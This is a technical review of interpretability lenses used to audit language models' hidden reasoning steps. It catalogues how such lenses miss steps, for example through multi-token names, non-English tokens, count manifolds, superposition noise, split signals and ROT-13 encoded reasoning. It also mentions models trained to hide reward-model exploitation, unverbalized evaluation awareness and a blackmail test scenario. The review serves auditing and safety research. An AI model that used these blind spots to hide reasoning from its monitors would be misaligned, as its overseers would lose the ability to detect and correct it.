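The two tests differ in several ways, and it isn't clear which difference explains the result. Brauer and colleagues ranked the hidden value only against other numbers, which excludes the stray word fragments that can outrank a step in the logit lens's output. They also compared the lenses at the best layer and position for each value. If a value lasts into the later layers, where the logit lens works well, a J-lens adds little. The models were different too.

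*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of lenses counts a hidden step as found if it ranks highly at any layer, so a lens that finds it only in late layers gets as much credit as one that finds it early. This may understate the J-lens's usefulness in the middle of the model.

The review also attributes most of the J-lens's lead to its use of later positions. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the Jacobian to the effect on the current position's output, the J-lens scored only mildly better than the logit lens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, the model may retrieve "basketball" at "Jordan", where it would be an odd next word. A lens that measures only the effect on the next word is likely to rank "basketball" too low.

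Other choices in building the lens matter less. By default, Gurnee and colleagues compute the Sonnet 4.5 Jacobian only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes adds noise to the readings. They suggest that the final layer is specialised for adjusting the next-token prediction and carries less meaning. Leaving it out slightly improves how well the lens finds hidden steps. The amount of text also matters little, since a J-lens averaged over only ten passages already beat both other lenses.

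One amateur replication on two small models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer of the first model and at all but one layer of the second. The main measure was recovery of the model's next token, at which the J-lens also does badly on Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens also did worse at predicting words up to five places later, which is a fairer test of what it is supposed to do. Neither measure involved a known hidden step, so the results don't contradict the claim that the J-lens is better at finding hidden steps. They are a reason to test the lens on each new model, especially a small one.

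A commenter on the review reported a test closer to an auditor's problem, which was to detect when a version of Qwen2.5-7B had followed a hint without mentioning it. A detector based on a published J-lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that used only word frequencies in the transcript. The gap was smaller than the commenter had required in advance to call the test a success. The lens may have picked up something about the hidden behaviour, but it wasn't clear that an auditor would learn more from it than from the transcript.

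### The first third of the model

None of the three lenses gives sensible readings in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. They almost never agree on the top words, and the J-lens's scores look close to random. The J-lens directions for different words also lie in a small part of the space at these depths, which probably makes the words harder to tell apart.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The early layers may still be doing low-level processing and contain nothing that the model could put into words. Or they may contain such content in a form that the J-lens cannot read, because its averaged matrix is an approximation and has the most computation to approximate when it starts from an early layer. An auditor needs to know which explanation is right, because a blank reading from layer 10 is correct under the first but may be a false negative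 under the second.

One of their experiments suggests that the model itself changes at about the depth where the readings become intelligible. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors:

blended input = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They varied α from 0 to 1 across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured, without a lens, where the resulting activation lay on the line between the pure B and pure A activations. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly along the line as α rose. From about layer 38, it stayed near one end and then jumped to the other, as if the model had selected one country.

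The jump makes it less likely that the boundary at layer 38 is purely an artefact of the J-lens, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers are empty. When the input was an unblended country, its name started to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers.

*R-lens* gives evidence for the other explanation. The post introduces a modified J-lens, also called the R-lens, which changes how the calculation works backwards from the end of the model to the layer being read. Each layer on the way can add error, so the early layers should suffer most. The R-lens makes three changes to this backward calculation:

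1. It treats the divisor that rescales each vector as a constant.
2. It treats the curved part of each activation function as a constant, so that the function acts like simple multiplication.
3. Where two signals multiply each other, it divides the credit evenly between them.

Changing the lens does not change the model's own computation. On most of the open models in the post, the R-lens put more hidden steps in the top ten than the J-lens did, both in the first half of the layers and overall. The advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. There was no advantage on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a type that uses only some of its parameters for each token).

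Some of the differences in individual readings are large:

| Word being read | Hidden content | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | appears at layer 2 | appears at layer 14 |
| "Jordan" (Michael Jordan) | basketball | appears at layer 4 | appears at layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | ranked first at layer 4 | never appears at this word |
| "Verona" | Italy | ranked first around layer 5 | ranked below 1,000 |

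These layer numbers are counts, not percentages of depth. In the sushi example, the full prompt is "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", so "Japan" is the bridge entity. The post concludes that the idea that early layers contain nothing verbalisable is "clearly false", at least for the models it examined.

The readings are good evidence that early layers contain concepts that can be named. They are weaker evidence that the model has already taken the first hop at layer 2. "Sushi" and "Japan" appear together in so much text that the link may be part of how the model represents the word "sushi", even before it has identified the question as being about a country.

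The post also reports a test of whether the R-lens directions matter to the answer. On 30 two-hop questions, deleting the R-lens direction for the hidden step lowered accuracy more than deleting the J-lens or logit lens direction on nearly all the models. However, these deletions were at the second-to-last word of the prompt, which is "originated" in the sushi question. The test is therefore evidence that R-lens directions matter in general, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the early reading at "sushi".

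Another test used linear probes trained to distinguish between ten items of the same kind, such as ten famous athletes. The probes usually reached 99% to 100% accuracy at earlier layers than those where either lens could read the relevant fact. The post treats this as a crude limit on how early a lens could work. The true limit is probably later, since a probe can tell Michael Jordan from nine other athletes by his name alone, before the model has retrieved his sport.

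The weakness in early layers may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to know whether a step is present. In most of the post's examples, the concept lasted long enough for the J-lens to detect it in later layers. One exception is "Italy" at "Verona". Another is "physicists" in a prompt that briefly mentions Albert Einstein. That word reached the R-lens's top ten at around layers 6 to 17 but never reached the J-lens's.

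### Names that take several tokens

All three lenses rank tokens one at a time, so a name made of several tokens has no entry of its own. In the J-lens, the concept of a prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) appears as "prompt" and "injection". A reader has to notice both words and combine them, and a program searching for the whole phrase would find nothing.

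Sometimes the J-lens shows only a fragment of the right word, and the fragment may be hard to recognize. In a test scenario about blackmailing an executive, its top entries included "black" and "ext". On a question whose hidden step was photosynthesis, its closest entry was "phot". The same can happen with numbers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that many models split numbers into separate digits, although they probably represent a value such as twenty-two as a single concept.

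Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on 126 multi-step questions whose hidden steps had names one to four tokens long. The J-lens ranked most one-token names in its top ten, but its success rate fell sharply as the names got longer. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens didn't help.

They developed a template lens to deal with this. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead naturally to the word and stop just before it. They ran the model on the passages and averaged its activations at the last position, which gave a mean vector μ_w for each word w. From these they calculated a direction for the word at each layer:

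t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

μ is the mean over all the passages, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how the activations normally vary. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot, and the small term λI keeps the inverse stable. The result is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to output "photosynthesis" from those where it is about to output something else.

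The template lens found hidden steps at about the same rate whatever the length of their names. It put "photosynthesis" near the top of its list and read "blackmail" as a whole word. When the model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the template lens's Tchaikovsky direction with its Beethoven direction changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Making the swap with the J-lens, using the first token of each name ("tch" and "beeth"), didn't work.

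The template lens also has drawbacks. Like the tuned lens, it comes from contexts in which the model is about to say something, and in early layers it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step. It covers only words that someone has listed in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Even when the next word the model wrote was on the list, the lens included it in the final layer's top ten only 67% of the time.

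The oracle lens, another of their methods, produces phrases that nobody has listed in advance. It uses one model trained to turn phrases into template directions and another trained to propose phrases whose directions add up to the activation. In the blackmail scenario, its output included "blackmail him by revealing". But after rescaling, the phrases account for only 31% of the variance in the activations on average, so they could still leave out much of what the studied model represents. The oracle lens also takes much more compute than the other lenses because it requires training two extra models.

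### The right concept in another language or form

A search can also miss a step because its list of target words is in the wrong language. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When they replaced the English directions with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The English readings therefore reflect something the model uses, at least on this prompt, and a list of only Chinese words would miss them.

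An English prompt can also produce tokens in another language. On the English question about the colour of a planet, the R-lens showed a Chinese token for "of color" just after the word "color". Searching only in the prompt's language, or only in English, can therefore miss an intermediate step.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* interprets the English readings more cautiously. An English word and its translation probably have similar directions, but if the English word's row in the output matrix is longer, its score will vary more between activations and it will reach the top ranks more often. It could then appear above the Chinese word even if the model had no preference for English. For the same reason, decoding could miss a hidden step whose word has an unusually short row, because the word's score would rise only a little when the model represents the concept.

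A list of targets should also include related forms of a word, since the J-lens showed "bigger" as well as "big", and the R-lens showed "physicists" where an auditor might have listed "physicist". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses groups of words to study a model that may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it. It adds up the probability that the J-lens gives to all the words in a group, so the result depends less on which word ranks highest. But unrelated words in the group add noise.

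### Steps outside the chosen layers

The same study searched only the range in which Gurnee and colleagues found the most meaningful J-lens readings, 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In the new model, which has 63 fitted lens layers, that is roughly layers 24 to 58. Fixing the range in advance prevents a researcher from trying many layers and keeping the ones that give a good result, but the best range may be different in the new model. Gurnee and colleagues report that the boundaries are more gradual in some models than in others. A step like "Italy" at "Verona", readable only near the bottom, would also fall outside the range.

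Searching only the last layers can also miss a step, as with the sum that Opus 4.5 worked out, because the next token tops the ranking there. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When they applied the J-lens partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word across a range of layers, but "edly", the rest of the word, replaced it in the final few.

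A strict rank threshold can hide a step even in the right layers. The tuned lens ranked "Mars" somewhere below "red", so searching the top ten words might have found it at layers where searching only the top word missed it. No ordinary threshold would have found "Italy" in the J-lens, where it ranked below 1,000. Gurnee and colleagues also report that at some positions and layers they can't make sense of even the J-lens's top words. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts with no single-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise.

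## Intermediate values that are not stored as words

The lenses all compare an activation with directions that correspond to words. A better lens or a longer list of target words can recover a value stored along a word's direction, but neither helps if the model stores the value in directions that don't correspond to any word.

To see how this can happen, split an activation into a part m(c), which changes with the hidden value c, and everything else. Apart from the final rescaling, a lens scores a word w by taking the inner product of the activation with that word's direction v_w:

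score(w) = ⟨v_w, m(c)⟩ + ⟨v_w, everything else⟩

If v_w is at right angles to m(c) for every c, the first term is always zero, and the word's score carries no information about the hidden value. Later layers can still use m(c), because their weights can read any direction in the residual stream without going through the vocabulary.

### Breaking lines without number words

Plain text often wraps at a fixed width. To continue it, a model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains, although its input is a series of tokens with no lengths attached. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this to test whether a model can use a number without representing it as a word. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model short passages of several lines and gave it one of three tasks:

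- **Line wrapping:** continue the passage.
- **Explicit report:** state the character count.
- **First letter:** give the first letter of the count, so that 46 (forty-six) becomes "F".

All three tasks depend on the same count. At each position in the prompt, they checked whether a two-digit number or a number word was among the J-lens's top three tokens. They then repeated the run with a swap, which replaced the lens directions for 40 to 49 with those for 60 to 69 at every position. On one passage, the results were:

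| Task | Positions with a number in the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line wrapping | 0 | wraps at about the right column | wraps at the same point |
| Explicit report | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| First letter | more than 20 | F | S |

The pattern held across eleven passages. The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Numbers almost never appeared in the lens during line wrapping, appeared moderately often when the model had to report the count, and appeared most often when it had to work out the first letter. The swap reliably changed the answers to the two questions but left the line breaks unchanged.

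The failed swap on line wrapping is weaker evidence than it looks, because a swap exchanges the amounts of two word directions in the activation and does little when both amounts are close to zero. The failure does make it unlikely that number words too faint to reach the top three were controlling the line breaks. But showing that the model holds a count in some other form requires finding that form and changing it.

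### How a model can store a count as a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this earlier in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the Anthropic paper *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which first appeared online in October 2025. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model was predicting the breaks in the right places.

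For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the activations after the second layer over all tokens with that count. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. Within those dimensions the averages form a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three. Each extra character moves the activation a little further along the curve. Such a curve is called a one-dimensional manifold because a single number can specify any point's position on it.

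A curve that bends through a few dimensions is useful because a linear readout of it can peak at a middle count, for example by responding more strongly to 46 than to either 30 or 60. If the counts lay along a straight line, a linear readout could only rise or fall with the count. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take up 150 dimensions. The curve blurs neighbouring counts somewhat, and classifiers trained to read the count after the first layer had a root-mean-square error of about five characters.

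The model finds the end of the line by comparing two curves, one for the number of characters so far and one for the line width, which it infers from earlier lines. Some attention heads, the units that make up attention, rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset, so the match is strongest when the line has a certain number of characters left. Combining several heads with different offsets gives a more precise estimate. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. This procedure doesn't require the model to represent the count as a word such as "forty-six".

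To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers changed its position on it. They took a text whose last line had 42 characters so far and whose next word, "aluminum", would not fit within the 50-character limit. They subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count c:

h_new = h − μ_42 + μ_c

Making this change only within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting those dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. A search for number words during line wrapping can therefore produce a false negative, since the model computes and uses the count. The absence of number words and the causal role of the curve were observed in different Claude models, so the argument assumes that the newer model counts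 in a similar way.

The format isn't unique to Claude. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied a helix for the same count in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model to bring this structure closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. The average line-break error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

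The obvious alternative to a lens here is a trained probe. A linear probe predicts the count very well from Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations (R² of 0.985), but somebody has to know what to train it on. The researchers behind the counting study first tried probing and patching without a map of the model's features and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

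Asking a model to count can make number words appear in the lens, but they may be the wrong numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to count silently while reading, the J-lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line, along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". On Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the instruction's wording. An auditor searching for the exact number would often miss a count that appears in approximate form.

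### Grammar without grammatical labels

A model also has to track grammar, and it can do so without the names of grammatical categories appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same passage after two questions, one that required predicting the next word and one that required naming a property of the text.

In the first passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared anywhere in the lens. When asked for the word's part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related tokens appeared at three positions. Similarly, in a passage that required a past-tense verb, "past" appeared when the model was asked when the events took place, but never when it had to continue the text.

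Four further examples covered dialect, formality, tone and grammatical number. For instance, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the decoding showed the dialect's name at few or no positions before the question about it. The model's predictions fitted the relevant property every time, so it must have represented that property in some way.

Another experiment measured tense directly. The researchers built a probe from the average difference between activations on past-tense and present-tense sentences. They removed the probe's J-space part so it could detect tense only outside the word directions. A real past-tense sentence raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens's ranking.

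The lens also responded in cases where the probe barely did. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose in the lens, but the matching probe stayed near its baseline. Across four such properties, with 24 examples of each, instructions to imagine a property typically raised its name in the lens by several standard deviations and moved the probe by no more than about one. A reading of "python" in the lens could therefore mean that the model is representing the concept of Python without classifying the code as Python.

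### When the word is readable but the task doesn't use it

In the line-wrapping task, the word is missing. Another experiment from the same paper found a word that is present in every task but affects only some of them. Gurnee and colleagues took eight passages of prose whose language was obvious but never stated, and gave the model four kinds of task. In each case, they swapped the passage's language for another in the J-lens directions. For a Spanish passage, with "French" swapped in, the results were:

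| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language to find a fact, such as a famous author | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Yes | Yes |

In other questions from the second kind of task, the word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. In the last task, the passage contained a sentence in French, and the model still detected it after the swap had supposedly made the surrounding text French too.

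Across the eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four kinds of task. The swap changed the answers to match it on essentially every trial in the first two kinds, but hardly changed the answers in the other two.

Checking a decoder by swapping the words it reads can itself produce a false negative. Suppose an auditor reads "Spanish", swaps it and finds that the model still writes Spanish. The auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use the passage's language when it continues the text. The model does use the language, but it doesn't depend on the word that the auditor changed.

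The swap covered only the question's tokens, not the passage. When continuing the text, the model could still have attended to the original passage, and the language's word direction might have played some role there. The line-length experiment doesn't have this problem, because its swap covered every position.

### Numbers that partly escape the lens

Numbers are hard to control through their word directions even in simple factual questions, not just in an unusual task like line wrapping. To test whether one word direction can serve many different questions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts in four categories, with 48 swaps in each. Swapping "France" for "China", for example, should change the answers about capital, main language and continent to China's. At normal strength, 42 of the country swaps gave the expected new answer, but none of the number-word swaps did.

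Number words were also the most weakly present in the activations before any swap. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may have a working representation of each number that doesn't line up with the direction for the number's token. An auditor using the J-lens would get a null result in either case. A better lens might find the numbers if the second explanation is right, but if the first is right, even a good lens for word-like content would miss them.

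Number words do sometimes affect the answer, though. On the sum "(4+17)*2+7=", Gurnee and colleagues traced how J-lens directions in Sonnet 4.5 influence one another and tested the result with swaps. Replacing the intermediate value 42 with 63 pushed the answer towards 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 pushed it towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The model was therefore computing with both values in a form that the lens could identify.

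Other parts of the same sum were harder to find. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the researchers concluded that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. Swapping the 7 had only a partial effect. The model had apparently combined the 2 with the multiplication sign into the single concept "doubled", and the 2 never appeared as a number. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, the correct result for 21 × 3 + 7. An auditor who searched only for numbers would have missed this step, even though the lens could show it as a word.

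A model can also hold numbers as positions on circles. Todd and colleagues studied this format in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model treats June as 6 and adds 4. A circle with period T represents a number v by the point

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

The numbers 3 and 13 fall on the same point of a circle with period 10, so that circle gives only a number's remainder after division by 10. Circles with other periods, such as 2, 5 and 20, supply the rest of the information. No single circle has a direction that represents only the number ten.

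Researchers trained the model to make its circles for the month and the offset more regular, without training it on its answers. Its accuracy on questions that go up to 95 months ahead rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when they copied only the improved circle coordinates back into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. The training must have changed something besides those coordinates, so the circles are probably only part of how the model does the task.

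A lens may still find a number that a model represents in a circular format, because the model may also represent it as a word. In the Claude experiments, 21 and 42 were readable, which shows that arithmetic can produce number words, whatever other formats the model also uses.

### How much of a concept the word directions carry

Measured by share of variance alone, lenses miss most of what matters. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each of many ordinary concepts by asking the model to talk about the concept and subtracting the average for 100 others. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance. In their probes for bridge entities in two-hop questions, the J-space part, made of 25 word directions, accounted for about 10–15% of a typical probe's variance.

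Variance says little about which part the model uses to reach its answer, so they tested the parts separately. On 90 two-hop questions, they replaced the bridge entity with another, such as China with France, using one part of the probes at a time:

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match the new entity |
|---|---|
| The J-lens direction for the entity's name | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
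| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word directions held at their original values | 6% |

The last row explains much of the 28%. A change to the remainder can cause later layers to compute the new entity and write its name into the J-space, where the rest of the model reads it. When the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant word directions fixed, most of the effect disappeared. So a bridge entity that no lens can read at first may still have to become word-like before it affects the answer, which would give an auditor another chance to find it in a later layer.

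The blocking could make the remainder look less important than it is, because holding the word directions at their original values keeps "China" in place while the remainder points to France. If the model uses both, the fixed word may pull the answer back towards China. 39% of the swaps in the J-space didn't produce the expected answer either. Some may have been too weak, since doubling the strength in the experiment with countries and numbers raised the number of successful swaps from 76 to 101 out of 192. Others may have failed because the model reached the answer by a route that doesn't depend on the word.

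Word directions mattered even more when the model had to report a concept. The model was asked to think of something in a category and then name it. Steering it toward a new item with the J-space part of that item's concept vector put the item among its top five outputs in 59% of trials. The rest of the vector, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%, and it had no effect when the word directions were held fixed.

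### English words inside a cipher

A model might also stop using words internally if it learns to write in a form that people can't read. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested a simple case of this. They trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "spider" becomes "fcvqre". The model still gave its final answers in English.

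They then asked the model 50 questions that each had two intermediate steps. For example, to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the steps are Sally Ride and California. In its encoded reasoning, the model named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

The logit lens often showed the English word while the model was partway through writing its encoded version. It worked best around layer 58 and much less well at layer 40. Fang and Marks used its top tokens to build a rough transcript, which a small language model turned into readable English without access to the cipher. A larger model then compared the result with the original reasoning. Transcripts from layer 58 matched it far better than those from layer 40, and keeping only the tokens with high scores improved the match further.

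Learning to write in a cipher therefore didn't stop this model from representing English words internally. However, the test was fairly easy, because the lens only had to decode words that the model was about to write in another form, not find a step it never writes. The training method also changed relatively little of the model, and the training examples were translations of the model's own English reasoning. Fang and Marks point out that both may have made the middle layers more likely to keep working in English. They think an encoding that develops during reinforcement learning could be more complicated and further from English.

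### Flexible reasoning and practised routines

Gurnee and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing flexible from automatic processing. A two-hop question is flexible because the model might have to use the bridge entity in almost any way, such as finding its capital, its currency or its number of legs. A shared, word-like format lets many parts of the model use the same value. Line wrapping is automatic because it always uses the count for the same purpose, so a dedicated mechanism can pass the count along in whatever form works best. In a separate experiment, they deleted the strongest J-lens directions, which greatly reduced accuracy on multi-hop questions but affected ordinary text prediction much less.

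The model's activations fit this account reasonably well. The researchers examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large dictionary of recurring patterns. After they excluded features that mainly predict the next token, at most about 15% had a clear J-space reading. The features outside J-space mostly tracked bookkeeping details, such as the loop variable in code that counts down or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

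Auditors face a problem because nobody can reliably tell in advance which tasks are automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an automatic task could be defined as one that doesn't need the J-space, but that makes it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass it. Intuition is also unreliable. In one experiment, a sentence implied a concept such as France without naming it. Deleting the "France" direction in the early part of the J-space's range hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. When the model was told to name a different country, the same deletion made it about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake.

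The evidence suggests that when a model combines facts to answer an unfamiliar question, at least some of its nameable intermediate steps will probably take a word-like form. There is much less reason to expect this for a routine that came up often in training.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become such a routine if training reinforced it enough. They didn't demonstrate a case, and readable words did appear in the two deliberately misaligned models they examined. One had learned to exploit biases in the systems that scored its answers and to hide this aim. On ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" were among the J-lens's top 25 tokens at the start of its response, but not in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions. But the words reflect a general disposition, and the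 researchers didn't test whether the model needed them to carry out the behaviour.

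## Intermediate steps spread over many directions, positions or layers

A hidden step can line up with the direction for its own word but have too weak a signal to rank above tens of thousands of other words. The model may also divide the step among several directions or positions, leaving each reading too weak to notice.

### Superposition and the noise in a ranked list

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model probably represents far more features than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This works if few features are active at once, but it causes interference. When a model represents webs, legs and counting at the same position, each slightly raises or lowers the reading for "spider".

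A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens also gives about 31 word directions per dimension, so any activation overlaps slightly with almost all of them. A lens ranks words by these overlaps, so a weak "spider" signal can rank below irrelevant words that overlap more by chance.

A simple example, which assumes that the word directions are random, shows how faint is too faint. Scale the activation and every word direction to length 1. The overlap between an activation and an unrelated direction then averages zero, with a standard deviation of

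σ = 1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

and the largest of 128,000 such overlaps is about

σ × √(2 ln 128,000) ≈ 0.076

(This standard approximation is slightly high, and the typical largest overlap is nearer 0.07.) A "spider" component of length 0.076 makes up 0.6% of the activation's squared length. Noise will usually outrank a component much smaller than that.

If the auditor decides in advance to test only "spider", the other 127,999 words no longer matter. A threshold of two standard deviations, about 0.031, then gives a false alarm only about 2% of the time.

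| Length of the "spider" component | Share of squared length | Irrelevant words typically ranked above it | Chance that the single-word test detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 0.6% | fewer than 1 | over 99% |
| 0.06 | 0.4% | 8 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 88 | 88% |
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 3,500 | 47% |

With a component of 0.05, a search of the top ten words would usually miss "spider", but the single-word test would usually find it.

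The drawback is that the auditor has to know which word to test. If the auditor tested 1,000 candidate words, about 23 would pass the 0.031 threshold by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm to 5%, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to about 0.061, which would lose most of the advantage over ranking the whole vocabulary.

Quadrupling the model's width to 16,384 dimensions would halve the size of chance overlaps, so a larger model may be easier to search in this respect.

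### Word directions are not random

Real word directions are related to one another. After Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, Gurnee and colleagues found "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean" in the J-lens. One strong concept can therefore fill many of the top places with related words and push a weaker, unrelated concept down the list. Related words can also help an auditor, who might guess "spider" from "web", "insect" and "venom" even if "spider" itself ranks too low to be noticed.

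Sparse decomposition reduces this crowding. It looks for a small set of word directions that add up to a good approximation of the activation, rather than taking the words with the largest overlaps. Once the set includes "whale", adding "fish" may contribute little, which leaves room for an unrelated word. Gurnee and colleagues report that this gives a less redundant list than ranking. But because there are more word directions than dimensions, many different sets can add up to the same activation, so the list is not the only possible account of what the model represents.

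They also used this method to estimate how many word directions are active at once, adding directions until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the typical count was about 25. This measure could not distinguish a bridge entity weaker than those 25 from noise, even if later layers could still use it.

Even the active directions may not be very strong. If 25 perpendicular directions equally shared a tenth of an activation's squared length, the component along each would be about 0.063 times the activation's length, which is less than the largest chance overlap in the 4,096-dimensional example. Real activations don't divide so evenly, and the strongest few concepts will be much easier to detect than the rest.

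### A signal split over several directions

Suppose the model represents the spider with a total strength of 0.2, but splits it equally over k perpendicular directions. Squared lengths add up, so each part has a length of

0.2/√k

When the signal lies along one direction, it is far above the noise. When it is split across 16 directions, each part has a length of 0.05 and would typically rank behind 88 irrelevant words. When it is split across 64, each part has a length of 0.025, and even a test of the right direction would miss it more than half the time.

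The information is still there in full. A decoder that adds the k readings with the right signs and divides by √k recovers a score of 0.2, while the noise stays at 0.016. A trained probe can learn this combination from labelled examples, but a lens can't because it scores each word along a single fixed direction. This is one reason a probe may find a hidden step that every lens misses.

### Adding up over positions

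A weak signal is easier to find if it appears at several positions. Averaging the "spider" score over n positions leaves the signal unchanged but shrinks independent noise by √n:

signal: s
noise: σ/√n

With a component of 0.03, "spider" would typically rank about 3,500th at one position. If the component appears at 16 positions, averaging the scores over them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to about 0.004 and the largest chance score to about 0.019, so "spider" would almost certainly rank first. The filler-token pipeline of Brauer and colleagues similarly adds up scores over all the dots.

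However, averaging over positions that lack the signal can hide a step that a shorter window would find. If the 0.03 component is at only two of the 16 positions, its average falls to 0.00375, slightly less than one standard deviation of the noise. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts with ten dots of filler, Brauer and colleagues found the first fact mostly in the first few dots and the second fact later. Copying only the positions where they had decoded a fact transferred most of the effect of one question's filler to another question, and the remaining positions had almost no effect.

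The noise must also differ at each position for averaging to remove it. If the prompt's format makes "answer" score highly at every position, averaging keeps it at the top, so Brauer and colleagues' pipeline also subtracts an average over other questions.

Pooling over layers helps less than pooling over positions. Each layer adds to the vector from the previous one, so neighbouring layers share much of their noise as well as their signal. The direction for a word may also change from layer to layer, so adding the activations could cancel part of the signal. Decoding each layer separately and combining the scores is safer.

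### Values stored by size instead of direction

Pooling does not help if a linear readout cannot separate the value from other values. For example, the number 47 holds two digits in a single quantity. No fixed multiplier and added constant will extract the second digit from every two-digit number, because the result also depends on the first digit. To read the 7, one first has to identify the 4 and subtract 40.

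In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a neural network that stores information in much this way. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store their memory of it in a single vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols. In the smallest networks, a symbol points in the same direction wherever it occurs, but its size depends on its position in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations", because anyone decoding the vector has to peel off the largest layer before reading the next.

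The experiments tested three explanations by trying to change chosen symbols in the network's memory and checking whether it then repeated the altered sequence. The first explanation assumed a separate linear subspace for each symbol, and the second a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The third assumed an "onion" representation, in which symbols at different positions share the same directions but are stored at different magnitudes.

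| Size of the memory vector | Sequences repeated correctly | Change succeeds: one symbol per subspace | Change succeeds: one pair per subspace | Change succeeds: onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Someone who tried only the linear methods on the two smallest networks would have concluded that the symbols were absent, even though these networks repeated nearly every sequence correctly. The linear search succeeded on a small control network with a different output procedure, so small size alone doesn't explain why it failed on these two.

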